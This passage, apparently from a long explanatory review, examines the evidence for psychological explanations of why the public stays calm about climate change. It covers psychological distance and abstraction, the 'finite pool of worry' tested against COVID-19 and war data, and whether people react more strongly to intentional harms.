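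Experiments can isolate the effect of psychological distance by changing only the distance. Van Valkengoed and colleagues examined 30 studies that tried to reduce it and found very little evidence that this led to more action. In a typical study, one group watched a video about local effects of climate change and another watched one about distant effects, and the two groups then had similar intentions. Keller and colleagues cite three experiments with different results. Jones, Hine and Marks found that reducing distance increased people's willingness to act or support policy, Halperin and Walton found that it decreased that willingness, and Mildenberger, Lubell and Hummel found no change. In a 63-country experiment, a treatment designed to make climate change feel closer slightly strengthened people's belief in it.

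The messages did not always change how distant climate change seemed, which may explain some of the failures. When perceived distance did not change, the experiment could not test whether distance matters. If most people already think that climate change is happening where they live, there is also little distance left to remove. The experiments are better evidence against using local messages to persuade the general public than against the idea that distance matters for the minority who see climate change as remote.

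Newell worries that if psychologists keep telling people that everyone finds climate change distant, people may underestimate how much others care and see less point in acting themselves.

### Does distance make thought abstract?

For years the link between distance and abstraction seemed secure. Soderberg and colleagues combined 125 studies and found that distance made people's thinking more abstract by an average of 0.475 standard deviations, a medium effect by convention. Researchers with ties to Trope or Liberman and independent researchers had found effects of about the same size. In a further 179 studies, distance changed people's judgments, predictions or behaviour as the theory predicts, by an average of 0.526 standard deviations.

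Soderberg and colleagues then checked whether studies with small effects were missing. In an unbiased set of studies, results from small samples should scatter evenly above and below the average. These results did not, so the researchers used a method called trim and fill, which adds imaginary studies until the scatter is even. It added 39 studies to the first set and 59 to the second, reducing the average effects to 0.299 and 0.383. The researchers still preferred the uncorrected averages, reasoning that imprecise questionnaires make real effects look smaller, which would at least partly offset the missing studies. They acknowledged that nobody could tell which error was larger.

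Maier and co-authors reanalysed the same data in 2024 with a different correction, robust Bayesian meta-analysis, and estimated that the true effect of distance on abstraction was close to zero. Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* argues that the method's starting assumptions can pull the estimate of a real effect towards zero. Trim and fill also depends on assumptions, and choosing between corrections cannot recover studies that nobody published. New experiments with enough participants avoid the problem.

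In *Does temporal distance influence abstraction?*, Sánchez, Coleman and Ledgerwood report a study at the University of California, Davis, for which they published their analysis plan in advance. Students entered the date of either the next day or the same day a year later, spent a minute imagining their life on that date, and then filled in the Behavior Identification Form. In the final sample of 485, students who imagined the next day chose an average of 12.6 abstract descriptions out of 25, and those who imagined a day a year later chose 13.9. They also list an unpublished study by Bar-Anan with almost 900 people, in which distance made the answers slightly less abstract.

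In the largest test, *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (April 2026), Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues coordinated 78 laboratories in 27 countries and regions. They repeated Liberman and Trope's 1998 experiment on time and a 2006 experiment by Fujita and colleagues on space, in which people imagined moving into a flat either 3 or 3,000 miles away. They also adapted these designs to likelihood and social distance, for which they had found no suitable original experiments. The table gives each effect in standard deviations. A positive number means that people thought more abstractly about distant things, as the theory predicts.

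| Experiment | Kind of distance | Participants | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberman and Trope | Time | 32 | 0.92 |
| Fujita and colleagues | Space | 68 | 0.55 |
| Sánchez and colleagues | Time | 485 | 0.28 |
| Bar-Anan | Time | 897 | −0.18 |
| Calderon and colleagues | Time | 2,941 | 0.08 |
| Calderon and colleagues | Space | 2,973 | 0.04 |
| Calderon and colleagues | Likelihood | 2,936 | 0.03 |
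| Calderon and colleagues | Social | 2,926 | −0.27 |

An effect of 0.92 means that if you pick one person from each group at random, the one who imagined next year will have the more abstract score about 74% of the time. With an effect of 0.08, this falls to 52%, hardly more than the 50% expected by chance. The results for space and likelihood were too close to zero to count as effects.

The negative result for social distance came from a fault in the questionnaire. Participants imagined the actions of someone similar or dissimilar to themselves. A 24-year-old British woman, for example, might read about Hannah, aged 26, who shared her interests, or Paul, aged 44, who did not. The abstract descriptions of these actions sounded more flattering than the concrete ones, and participants chose flattering descriptions more often for people who resembled them. When Calderon and colleagues adjusted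 for this, the effect of social distance disappeared and the effect of time rose slightly, to 0.12.

*The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a published reply, attributes the failure to inattentive participants, people answering in a language that was not their own, poor translations, and weak or confusing manipulations of distance. Some of these criticisms fit the data badly. About 17% of participants failed a question about the instructions, but the effect of time was still 0.08 after excluding them. The effects did not differ detectably between countries or languages, and they were no larger in the laboratories where people felt the difference in distance more strongly. The questionnaire was also sensitive to changes in abstract thinking, since directly instructing people to think abstractly had changed their scores by 1.42 standard deviations in an earlier test.

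The complaint about weak manipulations has more merit. Sánchez and colleagues made their students work harder at imagining the future, and found a larger effect. The reply also reports an effect of distance in time in a new study and in a reanalysis of part of the project's data. Distance in time probably does have a small effect on abstraction, at least when people are made to think carefully about the date, but that is much less than a general law covering all four kinds of distance.

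Other parts of the theory may have similar problems. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a conference abstract from the Society for the Improvement of Psychological Science, reports that 19 of 20 randomly chosen published studies failed to replicate with samples two and a half times as large as the originals.

Almost all of this evidence comes from everyday actions and short periods. Most of the experiments on time that Soderberg and colleagues collected compared dates no more than a year apart. Wider gaps produced larger effects within that range, so the difference between this decade and the 2080s might matter more than the difference between tomorrow and next year, but we can't tell from these data. In the one direct test on climate change, Wang and colleagues used two different scales to measure how distant climate change seemed to two groups of just over 200 Australians.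 Neither scale was strongly related to how abstractly people thought.

If distance makes thinking only slightly more abstract, any effect that depends on this change is limited too. Suppose that becoming one standard deviation more abstract reduced a person's worry by half a standard deviation, which would be a large effect. If distance makes thought more abstract by 0.475 standard deviations, it reduces worry by about 0.24. If the true figure is 0.08, it reduces worry by only 0.04, too little for an ordinary survey to detect. For the same reason, Calderon and colleagues ask how such a small effect on abstraction could explain the much larger effects on judgment and behaviour in the earlier literature. Either distance affects behaviour in some other way, or those larger effects are exaggerated too, or the questionnaire misses most of what changes in people's thinking.

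### Distance and feeling without abstraction

Distance might reduce worry more directly, by weakening the feeling itself. *Emotion Regulation by Psychological Distance and Level of Abstraction* (2022) combines experiments in which people either took a distant perspective on an emotional experience or thought about it abstractly. Taking a distant perspective weakened emotions by an average of 0.52 standard deviations, and by 0.64 for basic emotions, a group that usually includes fear. Thinking abstractly weakened basic emotions by only 0.2. It did not weaken self-conscious emotions such as guilt, and may have strengthened them slightly.

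These figures suggest that if remoteness calms people, abstract thought is not the main reason. They are consistent with the older finding that volunteers were less aroused when an electric shock was further off. However, they come from the same kind of literature as the averages that have shrunk in larger tests. Deliberately stepping back from an upsetting experience is also different from hearing about a hazard that was never close.

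How strongly people feel about a hazard may depend more on the images they have in mind than on where they believe the harm will occur. Leviston and colleagues had 52 Australians sort and discuss pictures related to climate change. The participants associated climate change most strongly with distant, abstract images, but pictures of local events provoked stronger emotions. A person can tell a pollster that climate change is already affecting her country and still think first of a melting ice floe. The poll would count her as feeling close to the problem, although the picture in her mind is remote.

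Worry can also cause psychological distance. De Guttry and colleagues interviewed 36 people in a flood-prone part of northern Germany, and some of them deliberately thought of climate change as far away because they found its consequences overwhelming. In a survey, these people would seem calm and describe the hazard as distant, and an analyst could wrongly conclude that they were calm because it felt distant.

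## Whether worry is a limited resource

Another explanation for public calm is that people can worry only so much, so worrying more about illness, war or unpaid bills makes them worry less about other threats. Psychologists call this hypothesis the finite pool of worry.

The hypothesis that worry is limited can explain why people stay calm about slow hazards such as climate change only if people worry about immediate threats first. Without that assumption, worry about the climate could just as well make people calmer about terrorism. Weber saw this problem in 2006 and advised scientists and policymakers to consider the whole set of risks they wanted the public to keep in mind.

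### Where the idea came from

Weber credits the idea to a 1991 paper by Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer, who were studying a different question, whether people prefer emotionally powerful events, good or bad, to happen close together or apart. They found that people generally preferred to spread events out, and explained this by proposing that people have limited emotional resources, which recover between events. On this view, someone who has just had bad news will cope better with more of it after a rest.

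We can't infer from a preference about timing how worry about one threat changes when another arrives. A person who has used up her capacity to cope might become more distressed about everything. Because that capacity recovers, the model also gives no obvious reason to expect calm to last for decades.

*Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions* (2021), by Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, traces the use of the finite-pool idea for environmental concern to a chapter Weber published in 1997. Her main evidence for the idea came later, from a small group of farmers.

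### Fourteen farmers

*The Role of Climate Perceptions, Expectations, and Forecasts in Farmer Decision Making* (Hansen, Marx and Weber, 2004) describes an exercise with 14 members of a farmers' association on the Argentine Pampas. In September 2002, they planned the next season's planting for a typical local farm and rated from 0 to 10 how much they worried about four risks. They then received a forecast of a very dry spring and repeated both tasks. The researchers told them that everything else, including the political situation, was unchanged.

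| Worry about | Before the forecast | After the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Politics, including taxes | 8.6 | 8.1 |
| Weather and climate | 7.5 | 8.4 |
| Prices of seed, fertiliser and other inputs | 4.7 | 6.5 |
| Prices of crops at harvest | 8.1 | 8.3 |

Hansen and colleagues took the rise in worry about the climate and the fall in worry about politics as some evidence of a finite pool of worry. But worry about input prices rose twice as much as worry about the climate. The four averages add up to 28.9 before the forecast and 31.3 after it, so the farmers' total worry grew. If they had not yet reached their limit, a finite pool would not explain why they worried less about politics. When Weber retold the study in 2006, she described the changes in climate and political worry but not the rise in worry about input prices.

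Political worry fell by only half a point, which was not statistically significant. No control group rated their worries twice without seeing a forecast, so the fall may have come from answering the same question again. Farmers may also have used the scale to compare risks, and marked politics down a little to show that the weather now mattered more. Or they may have reasoned that a tax on the harvest costs less when the harvest is small.

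Hansen and colleagues also found that farmers who worried more about politics worried less about the climate, with correlations of −0.50 before the forecast and −0.47 after it. With a sample of 14, the true value behind a correlation of −0.50 could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.8 to slightly above zero. Even a reliable negative correlation would not show that one worry had displaced the other, since some farms may be more exposed to drought and others to taxes.

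Weber's other example is that Americans seemed to worry less about the environment and civil liberties as they worried more about terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Polls that ask for the single most important problem can't confirm this, because when terrorism rises from 0% to 40% of the answers, the combined share of all other answers must fall by 40 points, even if nobody worries less about those problems.

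### The recession of 2008

The theory that worry is a limited resource drew wider notice after the 2008 financial crisis, according to the article *There's been a shift in how we think about climate change*. Researchers had noticed that concern about climate change was falling while unemployment was high. Lorraine Whitmarsh studied this in Britain, and Lyle Scruggs and Salil Benegal studied it in the United States. In *Beyond the finite pool of worry*, Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025) count both studies as some support for the theory.

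However, the change was partly in what people believed. Evensen and colleagues quote Whitmarsh's observation that people expressed their lower concern as doubt about whether the problem was real or severe. A shortage of worry would not obviously make anyone doubt the temperature records. People who have lost their jobs may doubt the problem because accepting that it is serious would mean accepting policies they feel they can't afford, in which case their doubt comes from a lack of money rather than a limited capacity to worry.

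A recession also affects a whole country at once, so its effect on concern is hard to separate from the effects of other events in those years. A better test is whether the people hit hardest by the recession lost the most concern. Matto Mildenberger and Anthony Leiserowitz tested this in 2017 with surveys that questioned the same Americans more than once. They found little sign that personal or local economic troubles explained the decline, and thought that signals from political leaders were a likelier cause. If they are right, concern fell during the recession, but not because economic worries displaced it.

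### Tests during the pandemic

COVID-19 provided a better test because it arrived suddenly, frightened people in many countries, and came shortly after some researchers had asked about climate change. Evensen and colleagues questioned the same Britons before and during the pandemic, and Gregersen, Doran and colleagues (2022) did the same in Norway, in *Did concern about COVID-19 drain from a ‘finite pool of worry’*. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, including Weber, measured attention as well as worry in the United States, Italy and China, in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (2023). The political scientists Oleg Smirnov and Pei-Hsun Hsieh used Twitter posts instead, as described in Stony Brook Medicine's *Study Shows Pandemic Led to Less Public Concern About Climate Change* (2022).

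| Study | Sample | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evensen and colleagues | 1,858 UK residents, April 2019 and June 2020 | Belief in climate change and its perceived seriousness | Almost no change |
| Gregersen and colleagues | 7,998 Norwegians, January 2020 and January 2021 | Worry | A small fall, unrelated to worry about infection |
| Sisco and colleagues | About 20,000 survey responses, plus tweets and news articles, December 2019 to August 2020 | Worry and attention | Attention fell, worry did not |
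| Smirnov and Hsieh | Nearly 19 million tweets, 2019 to 2021 | Number and emotional tone of climate tweets | Fewer tweets, with less fear and anger |

In the British survey, three of the four measures of how serious people thought climate change was did not change detectably. The fourth, its seriousness for "you and your family", fell by 0.1 on a five-point scale. After about three months of lockdown, 55% of respondents still thought climate change was a bigger threat to the world's future than COVID-19, while 33% thought the reverse. When asked about the United Kingdom's future, almost equal shares chose each threat.

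Evensen and colleagues considered whether school strikes and Australian wildfires had raised concern between the two surveys and hidden a fall caused by the virus, but found no relationship between having heard of such events and a change in how serious people thought climate change was. They suggest instead that climate change may have become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry. That could be true, but it makes the hypothesis much harder to test, because any worry that doesn't fall can be called permanent afterwards. They also asked about belief and seriousness, and people can worry less about a problem while still calling it serious.

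The Norwegian survey did measure worry about the climate, which declined slightly. The decline was mainly among people born before 1980, although younger people were about as worried about the virus as most older people. If worry about infection had displaced worry about the climate, climate worry should have fallen most among the people most afraid of infection, but there was no such relationship among the 2,065 people who answered questions about both. However, Norway had few COVID-19 deaths, and respondents were not very worried about catching the virus themselves. Gregersen and colleagues measured worry about infection only in January 2021, when people may have grown used to the danger, and they did not examine worry about jobs or loneliness.

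### When tweets and surveys disagree

The number of tweets mentioning climate change fell from about 8 million in 2019 to 5.6 million in 2020 and 5.3 million in 2021. Some of this drop might have happened without the pandemic, because 2019 was a year of large climate protests. But Smirnov and Hsieh also found fewer climate tweets when COVID-19 cases and deaths were higher, after accounting for media coverage, natural disasters and political events. Evensen and colleagues found a similar drop in Britain, where the share of tweets containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% to 0.064%. Tweets containing "covid" made up only about 1.5% of the total, too few to have halved the climate share by adding to the total.

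People in the United States shared 80% fewer links about climate change on Facebook as COVID-19 spread in the spring of 2020, according to *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* (Spisak, State and colleagues, 2022). Sharing recovered briefly that autumn, during record wildfires and droughts.

These figures are strong evidence that people talked less about climate change. Sisco and colleagues use the term "finite pool of attention" for the hypothesis that more attention to one threat leaves less for others, regardless of whether worry changes. This is almost certainly true to some extent, because people have limited time to read and post. Climate change may have lost attention partly because a problem lasting a century can always wait another month, while a full hospital needs attention immediately. If urgent events occur most months, climate change can repeatedly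 lose attention without anyone deciding that it matters less.

The dispute is over whether the tweets also show less worry. Smirnov argued that they do, because the remaining climate tweets contained less fear and anger. He told WSHU (2022), a public radio station, that these emotions underlie anxiety, while sadness is more closely tied to depression. According to the research, fear and anger are high-energy states that lead people to prioritize threats, whereas people can be sad about several things at once. But anger is a doubtful sign of worry, since a person may tweet angrily about a politician without being worried about the climate.

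The average tone of tweets can also change because different people are tweeting. Suppose 1,000 frightened people and 1,000 calm people each post about the climate once a week, so half the tweets are fearful. If half of the frightened people start posting about hospitals instead, 500 of the remaining 1,500 climate tweets are fearful. The share drops from 50% to 33%, although nobody is less worried about the climate.

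Surveys avoid this problem because researchers choose whom to ask, but a question about climate change makes the respondent think about it. Her answer shows how worried she is when reminded, which may be far more than she has felt all week. Tweets show what people bring up on their own. Both kinds of evidence can therefore be accurate if the pandemic left people as ready to worry about the climate as before but gave them fewer occasions to do so.

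Timing could also explain part of the disagreement. Surveys fourteen months apart, like the British ones, could miss a fall in worry that lasted only as long as a wave of infections. Sisco and colleagues reduced this problem by collecting data daily in six cities. In a table accompanying *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?*, an earlier version of their paper, each one-unit rise in the logarithm of daily COVID-19 cases went with a 0.01-point rise in worry about climate change, a 0.01-point fall in thinking about it, and a 0.06-point rise in worry about the economy. The loss of attention that people reported was as small as the gain in climate worry, and much smaller than the changes on Twitter and Facebook suggest. The surveys are good evidence that climate worry didn't fall when cases rose, but weak evidence that it grew.

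A later analysis, *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025), used nearly 24 million tweets from 2018 to 2022 and three standard lists of emotional words. It again found less fear and anxiety in climate tweets when the pandemic was at its worst. The relationship was strongest in 2020 and weakened in each of the next two years, as one might expect if the virus drew attention mainly while it was new. Even with more tweets and more words, this method still can't measure the feelings of people who stopped tweeting.

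### Worry that spreads

Worry about one threat might also increase worry about others. Psychologists call this affect generalization, and it would explain why sad newspaper stories make floods and disease seem more dangerous. Sisco and colleagues sum up their results as "worry begets worry" in a poster also titled *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?*

Many surveys have found that people who are more worried about COVID-19 are also more worried about the climate. This doesn't refute the finite pool, because some people worry more than others about everything. Suppose that a person's worry about the virus is

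V = T + v,

where T is her general tendency to worry and v is the part specific to the virus. Suppose also that her worry about the climate is

C = T + c − kv,

where c is the part specific to the climate, and k is the amount of climate worry that each unit of v displaces. If T, v and c are unrelated to each other, the covariance of the two worries (a measure of how far they rise and fall together) is

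Cov(V, C) = Var(T) − k Var(v).

If both variances are 1 and k is 0.5, the covariance is +0.5. Across the population, people who worry more about the virus also tend to worry more about the climate, even though each unit of virus-specific worry displaces half a unit of climate worry.

Asking the same people before and during the pandemic solves this problem, because T cancels out when their two answers are compared. Worry about the virus, v, was zero for everyone before the pandemic, so each person's climate worry changes by −kv. If worry is a limited resource, k is positive, and the people most worried about the virus lose the most climate worry. If worry about one threat spreads to others, k is negative, and those same people gain the most. If only attention is limited, k is zero, and people mention the climate less but report the same level of worry when asked about it.

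The Norwegian result looks most like a k of zero. Respondents reported their total worry about infection, V rather than v, which would make the relationship harder to detect but not remove it. Sisco and colleagues found something closer to a negative k, since people whose worry about COVID-19 rose also tended to become more worried about the climate. But something unrelated, such as a bad month or an argument at home, could raise a person's answers to both questions.

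The American part of their research gives another reason to doubt that worry spreads freely from one problem to others. In a survey of 5,059 people in April 2020, each extra point of worry about COVID-19 was associated with 0.49 more points of worry about the climate, 0.17 about the economy, 0.07 about immigration and only 0.01 about illegal immigration, which could easily have been due to chance. If fear of the virus made people more anxious in general, it should have raised all four. The uneven pattern suggests that the virus and the climate have something in common. Sisco and colleagues found that seeing the two problems as related explains only part of the link. Trust in scientists may also help explain it, since most people depend on scientists to tell them how bad either problem is. Party loyalty may matter too, because the analysis could adjust for party and ideology only roughly.

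Some older evidence still favours a limited pool of worry. After the 2011 earthquake and nuclear accident in Japan, Kazuya Nakayachi and colleagues found that people had become more anxious about some hazards and less anxious about others. Gregersen and colleagues mention that the hazards people feared less included global warming and chemical food additives. Additives have no obvious connection with earthquakes, so worry about the disaster seems to have displaced worry about additives. But people may instead have rated additives lower because the nuclear accident changed their idea of what a frightening hazard is.

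People may also re-rank their problems deliberately. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* (2026) lists this "rational prioritization" as an alternative to the finite pool. Someone who has lost their income may give air pollution a lower priority and tolerate more of it for a while without having run out of worry.

Experiments ought to separate these possibilities, because researchers can randomly assign who is reminded of a second threat, but those done so far have mostly measured support for policies. In *Credible Threat* (2020), Bostrom and colleagues had some American internet users focus on the coronavirus and others on climate change. People tended to support policies against whichever threat they were considering. The researchers interpreted this as evidence for a finite pool of worry, but a finite pool of attention would produce the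 same result. A more recent experiment by Genschel and colleagues, described by Błaszczyk and Dyczek, found that Europeans supported climate policies less when a message also mentioned COVID-19 or Russian military aggression than when it covered only the climate. A mixed message also contains less about the climate, so this too could be an effect of attention.

To test directly whether worry is limited, an experimenter would have to frighten a randomly chosen group about a new threat, measure how often its members later mentioned an old threat unprompted, and only then ask how worried they were about the old one.

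### War and climate worry

The pandemic may not have frightened people enough to exhaust their capacity for worry. Climate worry seems to have risen in Europe as a whole during that time. *Climate change worry in the times of the COVID-19 pandemic* (Stefkovics, Ágoston and colleagues, 2024) found an increase across several countries in two large surveys, and *Environmental preferences and COVID 19* (2023) reports more concern in Germany for at least part of the pandemic.

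Błaszczyk and Dyczek studied a much more severe threat, the war in Ukraine. In September and October 2023, interviewers telephoned 2,014 adults in government-controlled Ukraine. They asked how much the war had affected people's lives, from 0 (not at all) to 10 (completely changed), and how worried people were about suffering bad weather related to climate change in the next three years. Just over half answered 10 about the war. Of these, 56% were highly worried about the weather, compared with 40% of those who answered 6 to 9 and 44% of those who answered 5 or less. The difference between the people hit hardest and those hit least remained after adjusting for age, sex and region.

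If worry were a finite pool, we would expect the opposite. Błaszczyk and Dyczek suggest that a severe shock destroys people's assumption that the world is safe, making other disasters easier to imagine. They borrow a similar idea from the sociologist Ulrich Beck, who argued that experiencing one man-made danger makes people more aware of others.

The difference could have simpler explanations. It appears only among people who chose the very top of the scale for the war, and some respondents choose the end of any scale. People whose homes or power supply have been damaged also have more to fear from a storm or a cold winter, so they may have been estimating their own risk sensibly. Some respondents may have been thinking of environmental damage caused by the war, such as the flooding after the Kakhovka dam was destroyed that June. Without a survey of the same people before the invasion, nobody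 can tell whether their climate worry rose, or fell from an even higher level.

Other evidence on war is mixed. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* (2025), a review of research on young people's mental health, cites work in which climate worry fell during armed conflict. In an experiment in Germany, which was close to the war in Ukraine but not fighting in it, Rinscheid and Koos found that the war did not make people less willing to support climate action.

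## Hazards without an enemy

An impersonal hazard, such as a heatwave or a polluted river, does harm that nobody intends, unlike a war. People may stay calm about climate change because it is impersonal. Daniel Gilbert, a psychologist at Harvard, argued this in the Los Angeles Times in July 2006, after an editor asked him why people weren't panicking about global warming if it was as dangerous as Al Gore said. The essay also appears in *It's The End Of The World As We Know It* (Random House, 2006), a post on the blog for one of his books.

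Gilbert argued that the human brain evolved to respond to threats that are intentional, immoral, imminent and instantaneous. In his view, terrorism has all four features and global warming has none.

### Where the four features come from

Gilbert gives an evolutionary reason for most of them. Humans are social mammals whose survival has depended on working out what other people know, want and plan, so they pay close attention to anything a person does on purpose. For example, he says, people worry more about anthrax, which kills almost nobody in a typical year, than about influenza, which kills 250,000 to 500,000. Moral emotions such as disgust and anger also push people to act, but societies all have moral rules about food and sex, and none has one about the chemistry of the atmosphere. Gilbert thinks millions of people would protest if eating kittens caused global warming.

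The other two features concern time. Animals have been dodging approaching objects for hundreds of millions of years, but planning for a danger that has not yet appeared is a newer and less reliable ability. People also overlook slow changes. Gilbert suggests that drivers in Los Angeles put up with decades of worsening traffic that would have caused an uproar if it had arrived in a day. The evidence on shifting baselines gives some support to the claim about slow change, and the evidence on psychological distance gives less to the claim about imminence, but neither bears on whether people need an enemy to feel alarmed.

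The essay cites no experiments, and its evolutionary argument is hard to test because nobody can measure what alarmed people in the Stone Age. Gilbert writes that our ancestors' greatest threat was a man with a stick. But infection, hunger and cold killed them too, so evolution should also have favoured fear of dangers that no one intends. Disgust at rotting food seems to protect people in a similar way. Someone starting from these facts could have predicted that impersonal hazards would alarm people easily. Gilbert may still be right about how people react today.

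His comparison also covers only two cases, terrorism and global warming, while four features that can each be present or absent make 16 possible combinations. If people react more strongly to terrorism, intent could explain all, some or none of the difference.

### Sunstein's explanation

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein examined the same contrast in *On the Divergent American Reactions to Terrorism and Climate Change* (2007). He noted that the Iraq war had already cost the United States more than the country would have expected to pay under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on cutting emissions. He attributed the different reactions mainly to a rough, intuitive cost-benefit analysis. Americans thought aggressive measures against terrorism would make them safer soon at an acceptable cost, but they expected little near-term benefit from aggressive measures against climate change and were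 not willing to pay much for them.

Sunstein argued that several habits of mind distort this analysis. People judge how likely an event is by how easily an example comes to mind, and everyone could remember 11 September. They picture the worst outcome and neglect its probability. They give too little weight to the distant future. They also feel outrage at terrorists, the only one of his explanations that requires someone to blame.

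The two accounts differ about what would change people's minds. Sunstein expected Americans to support strong climate policies if the cost proved low, or if new information, perhaps from a striking disaster, persuaded them that they would benefit soon. Neither condition requires an enemy. If intent matters most, even a terrible hurricane should do much less to change minds than an attack would. Extreme weather has so far raised concern only modestly, but that doesn't settle the question, because many people who live through a storm don't connect it with climate change.

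### Why emissions do not seem wrong

People tend to judge intentional harm as worse than accidental harm, which Cushman (2015) calls one of the oldest and most reliable findings in moral psychology. The review *Moral judgment as information processing* describes an experiment in which participants read about Jenny, who was welding with a partner in a sculpture class. Versions of the story differed in whether she wanted to burn her partner, whether she thought the welding would do so, and whether it did. Participants' judgments of how wrong her actions were depended on what she wanted and believed, and hardly at all on whether the partner got burned. How much they blamed her depended on all three.

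Someone who drives to work wants to get there, not to flood a coastal village. By the standard people applied to Jenny, the drive should not seem very wrong, however much damage driving does in total. The driver's beliefs are less innocent than her wishes, since she has probably heard that exhaust fumes warm the planet.

Ezra Markowitz and Azim Shariff made a broader version of this argument in *Climate change and moral judgement* (2012). They gave six reasons why climate change does not register as a moral wrong. It is too abstract and complex to provoke a quick moral reaction, and people cause it unintentionally. People who hear that they share the blame protect their self-image by playing down the problem. Uncertainty about the outcome allows wishful thinking. Appeals to act usually draw on values that matter more to liberals than to conservatives. Many of the victims live far away or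 have not yet been born.

The paper is a review, and much of its evidence comes from research on other moral questions. The reasons it gives also differ in how much they explain. Polls suggest that many people believe climate change is already harming their own country. If so, the distance of the victims cannot explain much of their calm. A hazard can also be frightening without seeming immoral, as earthquakes are.

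### The same damage from different causes

*Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not* (2013), by Daniel Ames and Susan Fiske, tested whether intent matters by itself. In one experiment, 80 people read about a chief executive whose bad investment had cut his employees' pay. Some read that he had made a mistake, and others that he had done it on purpose so that the employees would work harder. According to Scientific American's *A "Blame Bias" Distorts Our Judgment*, people who thought it was deliberate rated the harm to the employees 39% higher, although the loss of pay was identical.

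In another experiment, 55 participants estimated a dollar total instead of giving ratings. They read about a town with a water shortage and saw a quick series of losses, such as $600 of ruined crops, that added up to $2,862. Their average estimate was $2,753 when nobody had intended the shortage and $5,120 when a man had deliberately diverted the water. People still overestimated the deliberate losses when they could earn money for accuracy. They also did so when they had a separate space for punitive damages, so they were not just using the total to punish the man.

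Scientific American describes the unintended version as an accidental diversion of the river, while the Association for Psychological Science's *Intent to Harm* describes it as a drought. If it was a drought, the two versions differed in whether a person caused the shortage as well as in whether anyone intended it, so the $2,367 gap cannot be attributed to intent alone.

Ames and Fiske attribute the exaggeration to a desire to blame. In their data, intent had no further effect on estimates of harm once they accounted for that desire. One experiment in their later paper, *Perceived intent motivates people to magnify observed harms*, measured the desire more directly by recording how much effort people put into blaming and how long they kept it up. Ames and Fiske think the exaggeration could lead societies to spend more on intentional harms than on natural ones that do more damage. This is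 plausible, but their participants were judging losses that other people had already suffered, and overestimating past harm does not necessarily make people more worried about future harm.

### Human causes without intent

Climate change is man-made but unintended, and people seem to judge man-made harm more severely than natural harm even when nobody intended it. *Human and Nature-Caused Hazards* (Siegrist and Sütterlin, 2014) reports four experiments. People evaluated the same outcome, such as a number of birds killed by oil, more negatively when humans had caused it than when nature had. They also judged nuclear power more harshly than solar power when given identical information about the risks. Siegrist and Sütterlin attribute both results to the affect heuristic, which can operate without any desire to blame someone.

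Rudski, Osei and colleagues (2011), in *Would you rather be injured by lightning or a downed power line?*, asked 185 people, mostly American students, to compare ten pairs of misfortunes. The harm in each pair was equally severe, but one version had a natural cause and the other an artificial one. Participants said which version seemed scarier, and a second group of 91 said which outraged them more. The table shows how many people chose each version in five of the pairs. The remaining participants saw no difference.

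| Harm | Natural cause | Artificial cause | Scarier: natural / artificial | More outrage: natural / artificial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths of 30 elderly people | Heatwave | Carbon monoxide | 16 / 148 | 8 / 61 |
| Evacuation of a town | Volcano | Power plant accident | 26 / 112 | 2 / 74 |
| Puncture wound | Dog bite | Stabbing | 21 / 140 | 8 / 59 |
| Electrical burns | Lightning | Fallen power line | 127 / 27 | 16 / 55 |
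| Lung cancer | Genes | Smoking | 122 / 17 | 53 / 26 |

The stabbing is the only clearly deliberate harm among the artificial causes in the table, yet the majority who found it scarier than a dog bite was about the same size as the majority who found carbon monoxide scarier than a heatwave. The comparison is rough because participants never compared carbon monoxide with a stabbing directly, but it suggests that a human cause can make a harm frightening even when nobody intends it.

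Of the two causes of burns, most people found lightning scarier but felt more outrage about the power line. A culprit can therefore make people angrier without making them more afraid, so an enemy might increase the demand for action through anger alone.

These results complicate the case for Gilbert's explanation. If people dislike man-made harm, they should mind a drought more when they believe emissions helped cause it than when they think it was bad luck. Accepting the scientific account of climate change should then increase their concern, even though that account involves no enemy. The survey presented the heatwave as a natural event, and many people may still think of heatwaves that way.

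### The value of preventing a death

The economist W. Kip Viscusi compared how much Americans value preventing deaths from terrorism and from natural disasters. He asked a nationally representative sample to choose between policies, with traffic deaths as the common comparison for both. Vanderbilt Law School, where Viscusi teaches, reports that people valued preventing a death from terrorism almost twice as much as preventing one from a natural disaster. The difference remained after accounting for how likely respondents thought each kind of death was.

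But they valued preventing traffic deaths about as much as preventing deaths from terrorism, even though hardly any drivers intend to kill. Self-interest may have raised the value they put on preventing traffic deaths, since traffic poses a greater personal risk to most Americans than terrorism does. Even so, people evidently do not need an enemy to put a high value on preventing a death.

Terrorism and natural disasters also differ in ways other than intent. In *Valuing the Risk of Death from Terrorist Attacks*, Robinson, Hammitt and colleagues (2010) start from a value of about $6.5 million that American regulators could use for each death prevented. This "value per statistical life" is estimated from how much money people will trade for small changes in risk. If each of 100,000 people would pay $65 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $6.5 million to prevent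 one expected death. Robinson and colleagues suggest that the value for terrorism might be twice as high, because people may see it as more dreaded, more ambiguous, less controllable and less voluntary than the workplace risks behind many of the estimates. This doubling is close to the ratio Viscusi found, although intent is not one of the four reasons they give.

### The roads after 11 September

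The strongest evidence that people react to terrorism is what they did after the attacks of September 2001. Many Americans stopped flying and drove instead, although driving is far more dangerous per mile. In *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (2004), the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that the switch caused 353 extra road deaths from October to December 2001, more than the number of passengers killed on the four hijacked flights. A later estimate, which accounted for the trend in road deaths earlier that year, was 1,018. Gigerenzer's estimate for the first twelve months was about 1,500, several times the number of people killed on the planes.

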